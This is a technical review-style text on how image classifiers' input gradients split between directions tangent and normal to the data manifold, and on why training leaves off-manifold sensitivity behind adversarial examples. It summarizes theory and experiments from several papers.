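Suppose we have a good estimate for a CIFAR-10 image, with 100 tangent directions and 2,972 normal ones, and that 20% of the squared length of an input gradient lies in the tangent space. The normal part is then four times as large in total. But each tangent direction carries 0.2% of the squared gradient on average and each normal direction only 0.027%, so a typical tangent direction carries about seven times as much. In general, if a share $s$ lies in $d$ tangent directions out of $D$, the ratio per direction is

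$$r = \frac{s/d}{(1-s)/(D-d)} .$$

The two parts are equal in total when $s$ is 50%, and equal per direction when $s = d/D$, which is 3.3% here. When $s$ is between these values, the network is more sensitive off the manifold in total but more sensitive along it per direction.

The two conventions are useful for different purposes. The total matters for adversarial attacks, because an attacker can choose a perturbation parallel to the gradient. In the example, 80% of the squared length of that perturbation would be normal to the manifold, and an attacker confined to the tangent space would achieve only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of the effect for the same length. The ratio per direction shows whether the network's sensitivity differs between tangent and normal directions at all, because the ratio would be about 1 for a gradient pointing in a random direction.

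An error in the estimated dimension affects the two conventions differently. In the same network, which has 100 true tangent directions, the estimate might find only 26 typical ones, or it might include all 100 along with 900 normal ones.

| Estimated tangent dimension | Tangent share of squared gradient | Tangent-to-normal ratio per direction |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5% | 6.4 |
| 100 (correct) | 20% | 7.4 |
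| 1,000 | 44% | 1.6 |

Underestimating the dimension barely changes the ratio per direction, because the 74 missed tangent directions are few among about 3,000 normal ones. Overestimating it severely dilutes the tangent average. The total share is unreliable in both cases. Estimates of the dimension of MNIST differ by a factor of ten, so a total share means little without the dimension used to compute it.

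### Measurements on image classifiers

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) avoided most of the estimation problem by constructing their own manifold. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, generated new digits from its decoder, and trained a classifier on these digits. The images lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024-dimensional pixel space, and the decoder's derivative gives the true tangent space. For CIFAR-10, where a decoder with few latent dimensions generates poor images, they passed the photographs through an autoencoder with $k = 144$ latent dimensions and used the reconstructions as the data set.

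They divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the length of the whole gradient, without squaring, and compared the ratio with $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is their symbol for the number of pixels. A random vector would have roughly this ratio, so the comparison is in effect per direction. They used the gradient of the predicted class's logit, which avoids softmax saturation.

On the generated digits, the average was 0.31, against a random baseline of 0.1. Squaring 0.31 gives a tangent share of about 10%, so the normal share is roughly nine times as large. But a typical tangent direction carries about 11 times as much as a typical normal one. For the CIFAR-10 images in the user study, the average was 0.27 against a baseline of 0.22, which gives a tangent share of about 7% and a ratio per direction of only 1.6.

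On the generated digits, the fraction began training at the random level, rose quickly in the early steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Some alignment appeared even when the labels were random, so it doesn't depend on the network learning anything meaningful about digits.

Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a network's gradients align with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that, in any space of more than one dimension, there is a classification problem that a two-layer ReLU network solves with no errors and the largest possible margin. Yet the network's gradient is tangent to the manifold at nearly half of the data points and normal to it at nearly half. The problem is artificial, but it shows that networks that generalize well don't always have tangent gradients.

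A year later, Srinivas and Bordt got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space with an autoencoder, projected random noise onto the tangent or the normal space, and measured how far a ResNet-18's output moved under a perturbation of fixed length. In networks with little or no robust training, the output moved further for normal perturbations than for tangent ones. Although their formal definition of off-manifold robustness uses total shares, this experiment also compares sensitivity per direction, because a random perturbation of fixed length in a $d$-dimensional space produces an expected squared response proportional to $\|JP_T\|_F^2/d$. Normalisation therefore can't explain the disagreement.

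The two results are closer than they sound. For small steps, Srinivas and Bordt's finding implies a tangent share below $128/3{,}072$, or about 4%, while the earlier figure corresponds to about 7%. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap.

The most likely explanation is that the two experiments treated fine detail differently. In the 2022 experiment, the network trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the detail that the autoencoder lost was also missing from the data. In the 2023 experiment, the network trained on real photographs and could learn to use that detail, but the estimated tangent space omitted much of it. Training time could matter too, since alignment falls late in training and Srinivas and Bordt trained for 200 epochs.

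The outputs also differ, because Srinivas and Bordt define the network's output as class probabilities. Saturation shrinks the responses to both tangent and normal perturbations when they are small, so it has little effect on the comparison at any one image. But it gives more weight in an average of raw responses to images that the network classifies with low confidence, and gradients may point in different directions on those images than on others. Applying both measurements to the same network and images would show which of these differences is responsible.

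### Singular values

One can also look for the sensitive directions without estimating a manifold. The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as $J = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain along $v_i$, in decreasing order. The tangent part of the Jacobian is then

$$\|JP_T\|_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\|P_T v_i\|^2 .$$

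The spectrum (the list of singular values) gives the first factor in each term but no information about the second, which is the share of each direction that is tangent to the manifold.

*Neural Expansion*, a preprint from October 2026, applies this decomposition to the Jacobian of a network's penultimate layer with respect to the input. It claims that a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, typically has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly different from zero, but the supporting appendix covers only MNIST. The number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the number of units in the layer, so the Jacobian of the ten logits would have at most ten, whatever the network had learned. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 512 penultimate units, the preprint reports 512 non-zero singular values, with the spectrum flattening between the 300th and 400th. The count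 of "clearly non-zero" values therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

A simple bound connects the spectrum to the preprint's generalization interval, the distance to the first change of predicted class in a given direction. Let $q$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. A unit step along $v_i$ changes the penultimate layer by $\sigma_i$ to first order, and the final layer, with weight matrix $W$, multiplies the change by at most its operator norm $\|W\|$. With $c$ classes, this gives

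$$\text{interval along } v_i \;\ge\; \frac{q-\delta}{\sqrt{c}\,\|W\|\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\delta$ bounds the error of the linear approximation along the way. The bound is long where $\sigma_i$ is small, but only if $\delta$ stays below the margin. This is a strong condition on a long path, since a unit that is off at the image can switch on further out.

The experiment used the MNIST network and 50 correctly classified images, with a search up to a distance of 20 along each singular direction. After one epoch of training, the intervals were about 7 in every direction. After 50 epochs, they had shrunk along the directions with large singular values and grown along those with small ones, and the average was about 11.5. Training therefore made the network's tolerance much more uneven across directions.

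*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (February 2026) summarizes the spectrum of large pretrained encoders by its effective rank, $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which equals $m$ if $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. On ImageNet photographs, Barlow Twins, which learns features that are uncorrelated with one another, has an effective rank of 28.8. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, ranges from 18.7 to 21.7 across three versions. DINOv2, which learns by imitating a slowly changing copy of itself, ranges from 21.7 to 26.8. Two versions of MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images, have effective ranks of 25.5 and 27.9.

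The calculation used only 32 probe directions, so the effective rank could not exceed 32, and the results can't be used to distinguish an encoder with 50 sensitive directions from one with 5,000. The larger of the MAE effective ranks is also very close to that of Barlow Twins, even though the paper groups MAE with the encoders whose spectra fall quickly. The ranking also depends on the input. The same MAE encoder's effective rank drops from 27.9 on photographs to 19.1 on Gaussian noise, while that of Barlow Twins stays at about 29.

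Training lowered the effective rank on noise in all 26 encoders, from an average of 30.9 with random weights to 18.4. So even in modern encoders, training concentrates sensitivity in fewer directions, at least among the leading directions that the probes capture.

### Few sensitive directions need not be tangent ones

The spectrum does not establish whether the few sensitive directions are tangent to the manifold and the many flat ones normal to it, or the reverse. *Neural Expansion* suggests that intervals grow fastest along directions aligned with the manifold, which would make the tangent directions the flat ones. But to classify digits well, a network should ignore many tangent directions, such as changes in the slant of a 3, and respond strongly to a few that turn a 3 into an 8.

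One of the preprint's measurements provides indirect evidence. The five most sensitive directions often accounted for 80–95% of the loss gradient, but typically only 20–40% of the difference between two real images. The high share of the loss gradient is expected, because the gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows and so favours directions with large singular values. The share of the image difference is far above chance, since five directions out of 784 would account for under 1% of the squared length of a random vector. The sensitive directions are therefore related to how images differ, but they also contain components that image differences do not explain. This does not measure tangent directions, however, because the straight line between two images generally leaves a curved manifold.

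*MaDeL* (2026) gives an example in which the training target determines whether an encoder is sensitive along or off the manifold. The paper considers autoencoders that receive slightly displaced data points. If the target is the clean point, the encoder's Jacobian lies, to leading order, in the tangent space, so the encoder does not respond to normal perturbations, whereas if the target is the displacement, the Jacobian lies in the normal space. The paper confirms both results on a two-dimensional spiral. An encoder with a narrow code has few sensitive directions in either case, and its Jacobian's spectrum alone would not show whether they are tangent or normal.

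### The Jacobian with respect to hidden activations

Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, studied sensitivity inside the network, using the Jacobian of its output with respect to a hidden layer's activations. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and applied PCA to each layer's activations. Over training, the leading principal components came to account for a much larger share of the Jacobian's squared size, so the output became sensitive mainly to changes in the directions in which the activations vary most.

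This share is cumulative over components. The alignment is incomplete, since reaching the same share takes substantially more components for the Jacobian than for the activations. Kang and colleagues say this is because the weights reflect activations from all of training, whereas the PCA uses only current ones, and because later layers can amplify components along which the activations vary little.

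They also used the alignment to improve gradient estimates. Adding random noise to the activations and correlating it with the change in the output gives an estimate of the gradient. In a layer with $n$ units, the activations occupy a $d$-dimensional subspace that contains a share $\alpha$ of the squared gradient. After a small number $k$ of perturbations, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $k/n$ for noise in all directions and $\alpha k/d$ for noise confined to the subspace. Confined noise is therefore better whenever $\alpha > d/n$, which is when the output is steeper per direction inside the subspace than outside it. On CIFAR-10, networks that learned from confined noise performed substantially better. This supports alignment per direction, but it could happen even if most of the gradient lay outside the subspace.

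Kang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Srinivas and Bordt, whose standard classifiers responded more to normal than to tangent changes in the pixels. Normalisation cannot reconcile the two results. If a small subspace holds a large share of the Jacobian in total, its advantage is even larger per direction, so converting Kang and colleagues' result to a per-direction measure would increase the disagreement.

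The way the manifold was estimated could explain this, because PCA gives a flat subspace, which can have many more dimensions than the tangent space at any one point. Suppose the data lie on a circle in a horizontal plane in three-dimensional space, and a function measures distance from the circle's centre. At every data point, the function's gradient lies in the plane, which is the subspace PCA would find, but is perpendicular to the circle. Similarly, a hidden layer's Jacobian could lie within the PCA subspace of the activations and still be mostly normal to the activation manifold.

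The choice of layer could also explain why the pixel and hidden-layer results differ. By the chain rule, the pixel Jacobian is the hidden-layer Jacobian $J_l$ multiplied by the Jacobian $A_l$ of the early layers. If the early layers turn faint pixel noise into the kind of activation change that real images produce, the output will respond strongly to pixel changes normal to the data manifold, even if the later layers are insensitive to changes outside the activations' subspace.

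Both explanations could be true, and the published measurements can't distinguish them. A direct test would map the pixel tangent directions $Q$ through the early layers, since the columns of $A_lQ$ span the tangent space of the activations. Splitting $J_l$ along that space instead of the PCA subspace would base the results for both layers on the same manifold estimate. If the hidden Jacobian were then more sensitive per normal direction than per tangent direction, the PCA subspace would explain the disagreement. The opposite result would suggest that the early layers are responsible.

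## Why gradient descent leaves off-manifold directions near their starting values

Trained classifiers respond to changes normal to the data manifold, although their training data contain little or no variation in those directions. Much of that response may come from the random initial weights. Some border pixels in MNIST, for example, are blank in every image. A weight attached to such a pixel multiplies zero throughout training, so it never affects the loss and gradient descent never changes it. If someone brightens that pixel in a test image, the network's response depends on the weight's random initial value. The same argument applies to any direction in which the data do not vary, even if it does not correspond to a single pixel.

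### The frozen part of each weight

Take a two-layer network

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(z)=\max(0,z),$$

with $m$ hidden units. Each $w_i$ is a vector of $d$ input weights and each $u_i$ is a single output weight. (Here $d$ is the number of inputs, which earlier sections called $D$.) For a training example $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ and loss $L(y f(x))$, the chain rule gives

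$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \big[\,L'(yf(x))\; y\,u_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\big]\;x .$$

The expression in the square brackets is a single number, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $x$ to $w_i$, and training as a whole adds a weighted sum of training inputs. If every training input lies in a subspace $P$, that sum lies in $P$ too. Training therefore leaves the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ exactly at its starting value, regardless of the labels or the number of steps.

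This holds only if the subspace passes through the origin. If the blank pixels are −1 instead of 0, all the inputs share the same normal component, and training can move the weights along that direction. The weights do not change along the other normal directions.

### How steep the frozen part is

Melamed and colleagues turn this into a bound on the gradient. They draw each entry of $w_i$ from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, set each $u_i$ to $\pm1/\sqrt m$ at random, and train only the $w_i$. Let $P$ have $d-\ell$ dimensions, so that $\ell$ is the number of normal directions, let $x_0$ be any point in $P$, and let $k$ be the number of hidden units that are active at $x_0$. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$,

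$$\|P_N\nabla f(x_0)\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}\,,$$

where $P_N$ is the projection onto the normal directions.

To prove the bound, we write the gradient at $x_0$ as the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active units, so its normal part is a sum of $k$ frozen vectors. Since $x_0$ has no normal part, the frozen vectors don't affect which units are active, and they remain independent Gaussians after training. Each entry of $u_iw_i$ in a normal direction has variance $1/(md)$, so the expected squared length of the sum is $k\ell/(md)$. The bound is half of this, and the squared length of a Gaussian vector with many entries very rarely falls below half its expected value.

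With $d = 1{,}000$, $\ell = 900$ and half of the units active, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.9/2}\approx0.47$, and the typical value is about 0.67. If the pixel values are around 1 in size, the input has length $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx32$. Suppose the output at $x_0$ is 5, where the logistic loss is below 0.01. A constant slope of 0.67 would bring the output to zero after a distance of 7.5, about a quarter of the length of the input. In higher dimensions this distance is a smaller fraction of the input's length, because the length grows as $\sqrt d$ and the output at the least confident training points grows much more slowly.

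A slope at one point need not persist farther away, but *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that two-layer networks in the same setting are almost linear over intermediate distances in directions orthogonal to the data.

The bound applies to the total normal gradient, so it does not show that a typical normal direction is steeper than a typical tangent one. In the example, a total of 0.67 spread over 900 normal directions gives each a gain of about 0.022, the same as every direction had before training. Training then changes only the tangent gains, and fitting the labels usually has to increase them. When it does, the typical tangent direction ends up steeper, though the normal gradient may still be larger in total. Bordt and colleagues found this combination on their generated digits. Leftover initial weights alone therefore cannot explain why the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers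 of Srinivas and Bordt responded more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones of the same length.

### One direction that flips many inputs

The second theorem of Melamed and colleagues constructs an adversarial perturbation directly. Write $\hat w_i$ for the frozen part of $w_i$, and consider the direction

$$\sum_{i:\,u_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\sum_{i:\,u_i>0}\hat w_i .$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A step in this direction therefore raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every unit with a positive one, and both changes push $f$ down. The opposite step pushes $f$ up. Since the direction depends only on the frozen weights, it is the same for every input in $P$, and only the sign and length of the step vary. A sufficient length is

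$$8\sqrt2\;|f(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}\,,$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. If $k'/m$ and $\ell/d$ stay constant as $d$ grows, the perturbation becomes very small relative to the input.

The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which severely limits the network's width. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\ell=900$, the network can have at most three hidden units. Even for an ImageNet photograph, with 150,528 inputs and nearly as many normal directions, the limit is only about 200 units. Melamed and colleagues call the assumption a technical limitation of their proof. The constants are also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and oppose the prediction, the bound on the perturbation's length is 48 times the output, so an output of 5 allows a perturbation of length 240 on an input of length 32. The theorem shows how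 the perturbation scales with dimension, but it doesn't guarantee a small one in a network with a thousand inputs.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

One way to reduce the leftover randomness is to start with smaller random weights. When the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with the same high probability. Setting $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$, far below the usual $1/\sqrt d$, brings the gradient under $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in the example. Changing an output of order 1 then takes a perturbation about as long as the input.

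The other remedy is L2 regularization, or weight decay, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the loss. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies the frozen part by $1-\eta\lambda$, and nothing restores it because the gradient of the data loss has no component in the normal directions. After $T$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ remains. If $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, about 14% is left after 20,000 steps, and the typical normal gradient in the example falls from 0.67 to 0.09. Getting it below $1/\sqrt d$ with the theorem's guarantee would take about 38,000 steps. The learning rate usually falls during training, in which case the shrinkage depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so the last part of the schedule adds little.

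Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on toy problems and trained all the layers, a case their theorems do not cover. One experiment used seven points on a diagonal line in the plane. The decision boundary of a two-layer network with 100 hidden units ran close to the points after ordinary training, so a small step off the line changed the prediction. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

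They also measured the effect with adversarial attacks on three-layer networks. One data set was random points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST projected onto 32 principal components. As they reduced the initial weights of the first layer, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the projection removed all variation outside the 32 components, so the experiment does not show how much the mechanism matters for ordinary MNIST.

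### What depth does in linear networks

In a deep network, sensitivity to off-manifold directions can change during training even though the first layer's weights in those directions are frozen, because later layers multiply those weights and do change. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, study this in linear networks, whose layers multiply out to a single weight vector $w$ with $f(x) = w\cdot x$. In a network with one layer, the normal part of $w$ is frozen. With $L$ layers, under gradient flow and a suitable balance between the initial layers, the equation for $w$ has an extra term along $w$ itself, which stretches or shrinks the whole vector, including its normal part.

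The case of one tangent weight $w_x$ and one much smaller normal weight $w_y$ is easy to solve. Dividing one of their equations by the other gives

$$\frac{dw_y}{dw_x} = \frac{(L-1)\,w_xw_y}{L\,w_x^2+w_y^2} \approx \frac{L-1}{L}\,\frac{w_y}{w_x},$$

so $w_y$ changes in proportion to $w_x^{(L-1)/L}$. If $w_x$ has to grow tenfold to fit the labels, $w_y$ grows by a factor of 3.2 with two layers and 6.3 with five, though no training example contains any information about it. If $w_x$ starts too large and has to shrink tenfold, $w_y$ shrinks by the same factors. Depth can therefore make a linear network either more or less sensitive off the manifold, depending on where it starts. Training usually makes a classifier's outputs grow, so an increase seems the likelier outcome.

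There is no such formula for deep ReLU networks, but He et al. prove that the normal part of the first layer stays at its initial value regardless of depth, and that its effect on the output is at most proportional to the product of the norms of the later weight matrices. In their experiments, weight decay reduced the response to normal perturbations, but stronger decay also raised the training and test loss.

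### What noise in the data does

Adding noise to the training inputs gives gradient descent something to learn from in the normal directions. He and colleagues consider noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in those directions, with labels that do not depend on it. In a linear network trained on $N$ examples, the best-fitting normal weights then have size at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma\sqrt N}\,,$$

where $C$ depends on the labels and the data distribution. The noise has nothing to do with the labels, but in a finite sample it correlates with them by chance, to a degree of order $1/\sqrt N$. Because the noise is small, the network needs weights larger by a factor of $1/\sigma$ to exploit that correlation. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it takes 10,000 examples to bring the bound down to $C$. A little noise can thus be worse than none when data are scarce, since without any noise the weights would have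 stayed at their modest initial values. Training also takes a time of order $1/\sigma^2$ to reach the best fit, so stopping early can prevent the damage.

ReLU networks benefit less from extra data than linear networks do. In a linear network, ten times as many examples reduce the squared response to a normal perturbation about tenfold. He and colleagues fitted the same trend for ReLU networks with two, four and six layers and between one and ten normal directions. Their exponents imply that ten times as many examples reduce the squared response by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.9.

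Without knowing the manifold, one has to add noise to every input, which also moves examples along the manifold to places where their labels may be wrong. On a curved manifold, normal noise larger than the reach can also produce contradictory labels. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) use the manifold's geometry to move training points along it, and report better generalization on highly curved manifolds. But noise along a flat manifold stays in its subspace, so it would leave the frozen weights unchanged.

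### Small variance means slow learning

Photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so few weights are exactly frozen. Linear regression shows what happens to them. Let the loss be $\frac12\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x-g)^2$ with target $g$ and centred inputs, and choose the principal components of the data as axes, with variance $s_j^2$ along axis $j$. The gradient for $w_j$ is $s_j^2(w_j-w_j^*)$, where $w_j^*$ is the best value, so after $t$ steps

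$$w_j(t)-w_j^* = (1-\eta s_j^2)^t\,\big(w_j(0)-w_j^*\big).$$

Training diverges if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/s_1^2$, where $s_1^2$ is the largest variance. With $\eta=1/s_1^2$, the error along axis $j$ shrinks by a fraction $s_j^2/s_1^2$ per step. If the standard deviation along an axis is a hundredth of the largest, this fraction is 0.0001, and 14% of the initial error remains after 20,000 steps. The arithmetic is the same as for weight decay, except that the weight approaches $w_j^*$ instead of zero. If $s_j=0$, the weight stays at its starting value.

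In Melamed and colleagues' PCA of CIFAR-10, the first 98 components have about 525 times the average variance of the last 2,856, so a linear model would learn a typical direction in the last group about 525 times more slowly than one in the first.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for classification with logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They redefine "off-manifold" to mean low-variance features, which may carry information about the class, unlike a step perpendicular to a data subspace, which never does. In their illustration, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little and distinguishes the remaining birds from insects. The number of steps needed to learn the weights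 on low-variance features grows as $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$, the ratio of the high variance to the low variance.

This matters most when the classes overlap in the high-variance features. The loss then falls quickly to a threshold of order $\nu\ln2$, where $\nu$ measures the overlap, and falls slowly after that. With an overlap of 1%, this is about 0.007, and many people would assume that training had converged. At that point the classifier may label the data almost perfectly while its boundary is still close to many examples.

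If classifiers are vulnerable because gradient descent leaves off-manifold directions near their starting values, much longer training should make them more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST for up to 1,000 epochs, using either Adam alone or Adam combined with KFAC. Adam is an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and KFAC is an approximate second-order method that takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. Robustness to adversarial attacks kept rising long after the training loss was close to zero, and it rose faster with KFAC. With KFAC, the network classified about 80% of test images correctly under perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with 3.5% in earlier work on ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 epochs with Adam, accuracy under attack reached about 60%, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial training.

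Those figures may overstate the gain in robustness. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which shrinks toward zero as the network becomes more confident, and rounding errors can then leave the attack with no useful direction. Longer training makes this worse. An attack on the logits, or one that uses no gradients, would show whether the networks had become robust or only harder to attack in this way. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalization. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward a different kind of classifier, not to slow learning.

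Further training also has a theoretical limit. It removes sensitivity along a low-variance direction that is useless for the task, because $w_j^*$ is zero there. If the direction is useful, the classes may still differ only slightly along it, and the network then needs a steep response to use that difference. Training cannot make the classifier robust to perturbations as large as the difference.

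### Curved manifolds, later layers and convolutions

The frozen-weight argument applies only to directions orthogonal to the span of the training inputs. On a curved manifold, that span can contain many directions that are normal to the manifold at a given point. For example, data on a circle centred at the origin are one-dimensional but span the whole plane, so no weights are frozen. The normal at a point $x$ is the direction of $x$ itself, and a gradient step on that example moves the weights exactly along it. For MNIST, the gap between the PCA dimension and the neighbour-based estimates suggests that perhaps 140 directions are normal to the data at a given image but well represented elsewhere in the data set. Training determines the weights in those directions, and the theorems do not cover them. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem, and it appears to remain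 open.

A similar derivation applies to activations in later layers. Each update to a unit's incoming weights is a multiple of the activations that feed it, so if those activations stayed in one subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it would not change. But the subspace moves as the earlier layers change during training. Activations with no component along a direction at the end of training may have had one earlier, and the weights would then keep the changes made at that time.

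Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter's update is a weighted sum of image patches from all positions. A blank pixel in the corner of an MNIST image has no weights of its own, since the filter that covers it also covers pen strokes elsewhere. A filter's weights stay at their starting values along a direction only if no patch varies along it. Photographs probably have very few such directions. However, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so patches vary little along fine checkerboard patterns, and learning should be slow there. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns convolutional networks with random weights. Extending such a result to trained networks would require showing that training preserves enough of the initial filters.

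Even a complete theory of directions normal to the data manifold would not explain all adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier experiments that also found adversarial examples on the manifold, where the data do constrain the weights.

### Adam leaves the span of the data

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whose steps are combinations of training inputs. Adam and RMSProp divide each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size. If they used only the current gradient, they would reduce to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

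Suppose all the data lie along the direction $(3,1)$ in the plane, and a linear model with zero initial weights has to output 1 at the point $(3,1)$. Gradient descent moves along $(3,1)$ and reaches $w=(0.3,0.1)$, which has no component normal to the data. Sign descent moves along $(1,1)$ and reaches $w=(0.25,0.25)$, which fits equally well but has a normal component of 0.16, half the size of its tangent component of 0.32. Smaller initial weights would not prevent this, because the optimizer creates the normal sensitivity. Under sign descent, a weight attached to a pixel that is always zero does not move, since its gradient is zero, but a weight attached to a very faint pixel takes full-size steps despite its small gradients.

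*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, on seven data sets. The trained networks had similar test accuracy, but those trained with SGD kept much more of it under random noise and adversarial perturbations. Removing some frequencies from the training images had almost no effect on accuracy, yet networks trained with the adaptive methods were sensitive to changes in those frequencies. Ma and colleagues argue that the training objective requires a network to use relevant information correctly but barely constrains what it does with the rest. The networks trained with Adam and RMSProp also often had larger Lipschitz constants, which means a higher limit on how steep the function can be. These results are consistent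 with the two-dimensional example but don't confirm it, because the measurements did not separate tangent from normal directions.

The result seems to conflict with experiments by Haldar and colleagues, in which faster learning along low-variance directions was associated with greater robustness. One possible explanation is that Adam rescales individual weights, so it can move the network along useless directions that happen to be diagonal to the pixel axes. KFAC accounts for correlations between inputs, so it can speed up learning along a low-variance direction without this side effect. Comparing SGD, Adam and KFAC on the same networks, with the normal and tangent parts of the logit gradient measured separately, would test this explanation.

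## Where decision boundaries lie relative to the data

A steep slope off the manifold changes a prediction only if the perturbation is large enough to reach the decision boundary. If the correct class's logit exceeds the next highest by $q$, and the gradient of this difference has length $G$, the boundary is about $q/G$ away, as long as the slope stays roughly constant. If only a share $s$ of the squared gradient lies in directions tangent to the manifold, a path along the manifold has to be about $q/(G\sqrt s)$ long to reach the boundary, which is five times as far when $s$ is 4%.

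There are several geometric explanations for why the decision boundary is so close to the data in the other directions. According to a rival explanation, the perturbations that cross the boundary carry real information about the classes, which is hard to explain by geometry alone.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, start with linear classifiers. Suppose the data are points on a floor, with one class on the left and the other on the right, and the decision boundary is a vertical wall between them. Tilting the wall until it is nearly flat, without moving the line where it meets the floor, leaves every point's label unchanged but brings the wall just above one class and just below the other. A tilt of $\theta$ reduces a point's distance from the wall from $a$ to $a\cos\theta$, which is 16% of the original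 distance at 81°.

Real data also vary a little in height. If the heights have variance $v_z$, the horizontal positions have variance $v$, and both are Gaussian, tilting an upright wall by $\theta$ changes the predicted label of a fraction

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta\right)$$

of the data. When $v_z/v$ is one in a million, a tilt of 81° changes 0.2% of the labels. Bringing the wall to 1% of its original distance takes a tilt of 89.4° and changes about 3%. So accuracy barely constrains the tilt until it is extreme, and if the height never varies, accuracy doesn't constrain it at all.

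Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They made images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other, and trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. It used only the right half, and the smallest change that moved an image to its boundary turned that half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. They then replaced 5% of the images with random ones. A regularized SVM tilted by only 3° from the direction that joins the class averages. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image and tilted by 87°, and faint, meaningless noise changed its predictions.

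When Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization of an SVM trained on handwritten 3s and 7s, the tilt of its decision boundary rose from 4° to 83°, and its weights shifted towards low-variance directions. The boundary never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance. A neural network's random starting weights can produce a tilt in those directions, so overfitting and leftover initialization are separate causes of tilt. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

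### Codimension

The codimension of a $d$-dimensional manifold in $D$ dimensions is $D-d$, the number of normal directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a classifier that withstands every perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has to be right throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold. The tube has all $D$ dimensions, even if the manifold has only two. They prove that balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around $N$ training points fill at most a fraction of order

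$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{D-d}\right)^{d/2}\frac{N\,\varepsilon^d}{V}$$

of the tube, where $V$ is the manifold's own $d$-dimensional volume. Take two flat square sheets of side 20 with 450 training points spread evenly over them. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both sheets completely, but in 500 dimensions they fill at most 0.7% of the tube. Being right close to every training point therefore guarantees very little about the rest of the tube.

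Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that networks trained to separate two concentric circles became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. They also measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the normal space, and presented the small angles as evidence that the perturbations point off the manifold. But when there are many normal directions, most random directions also make a small angle with the normal space. The last column below gives the share expected by chance.

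| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
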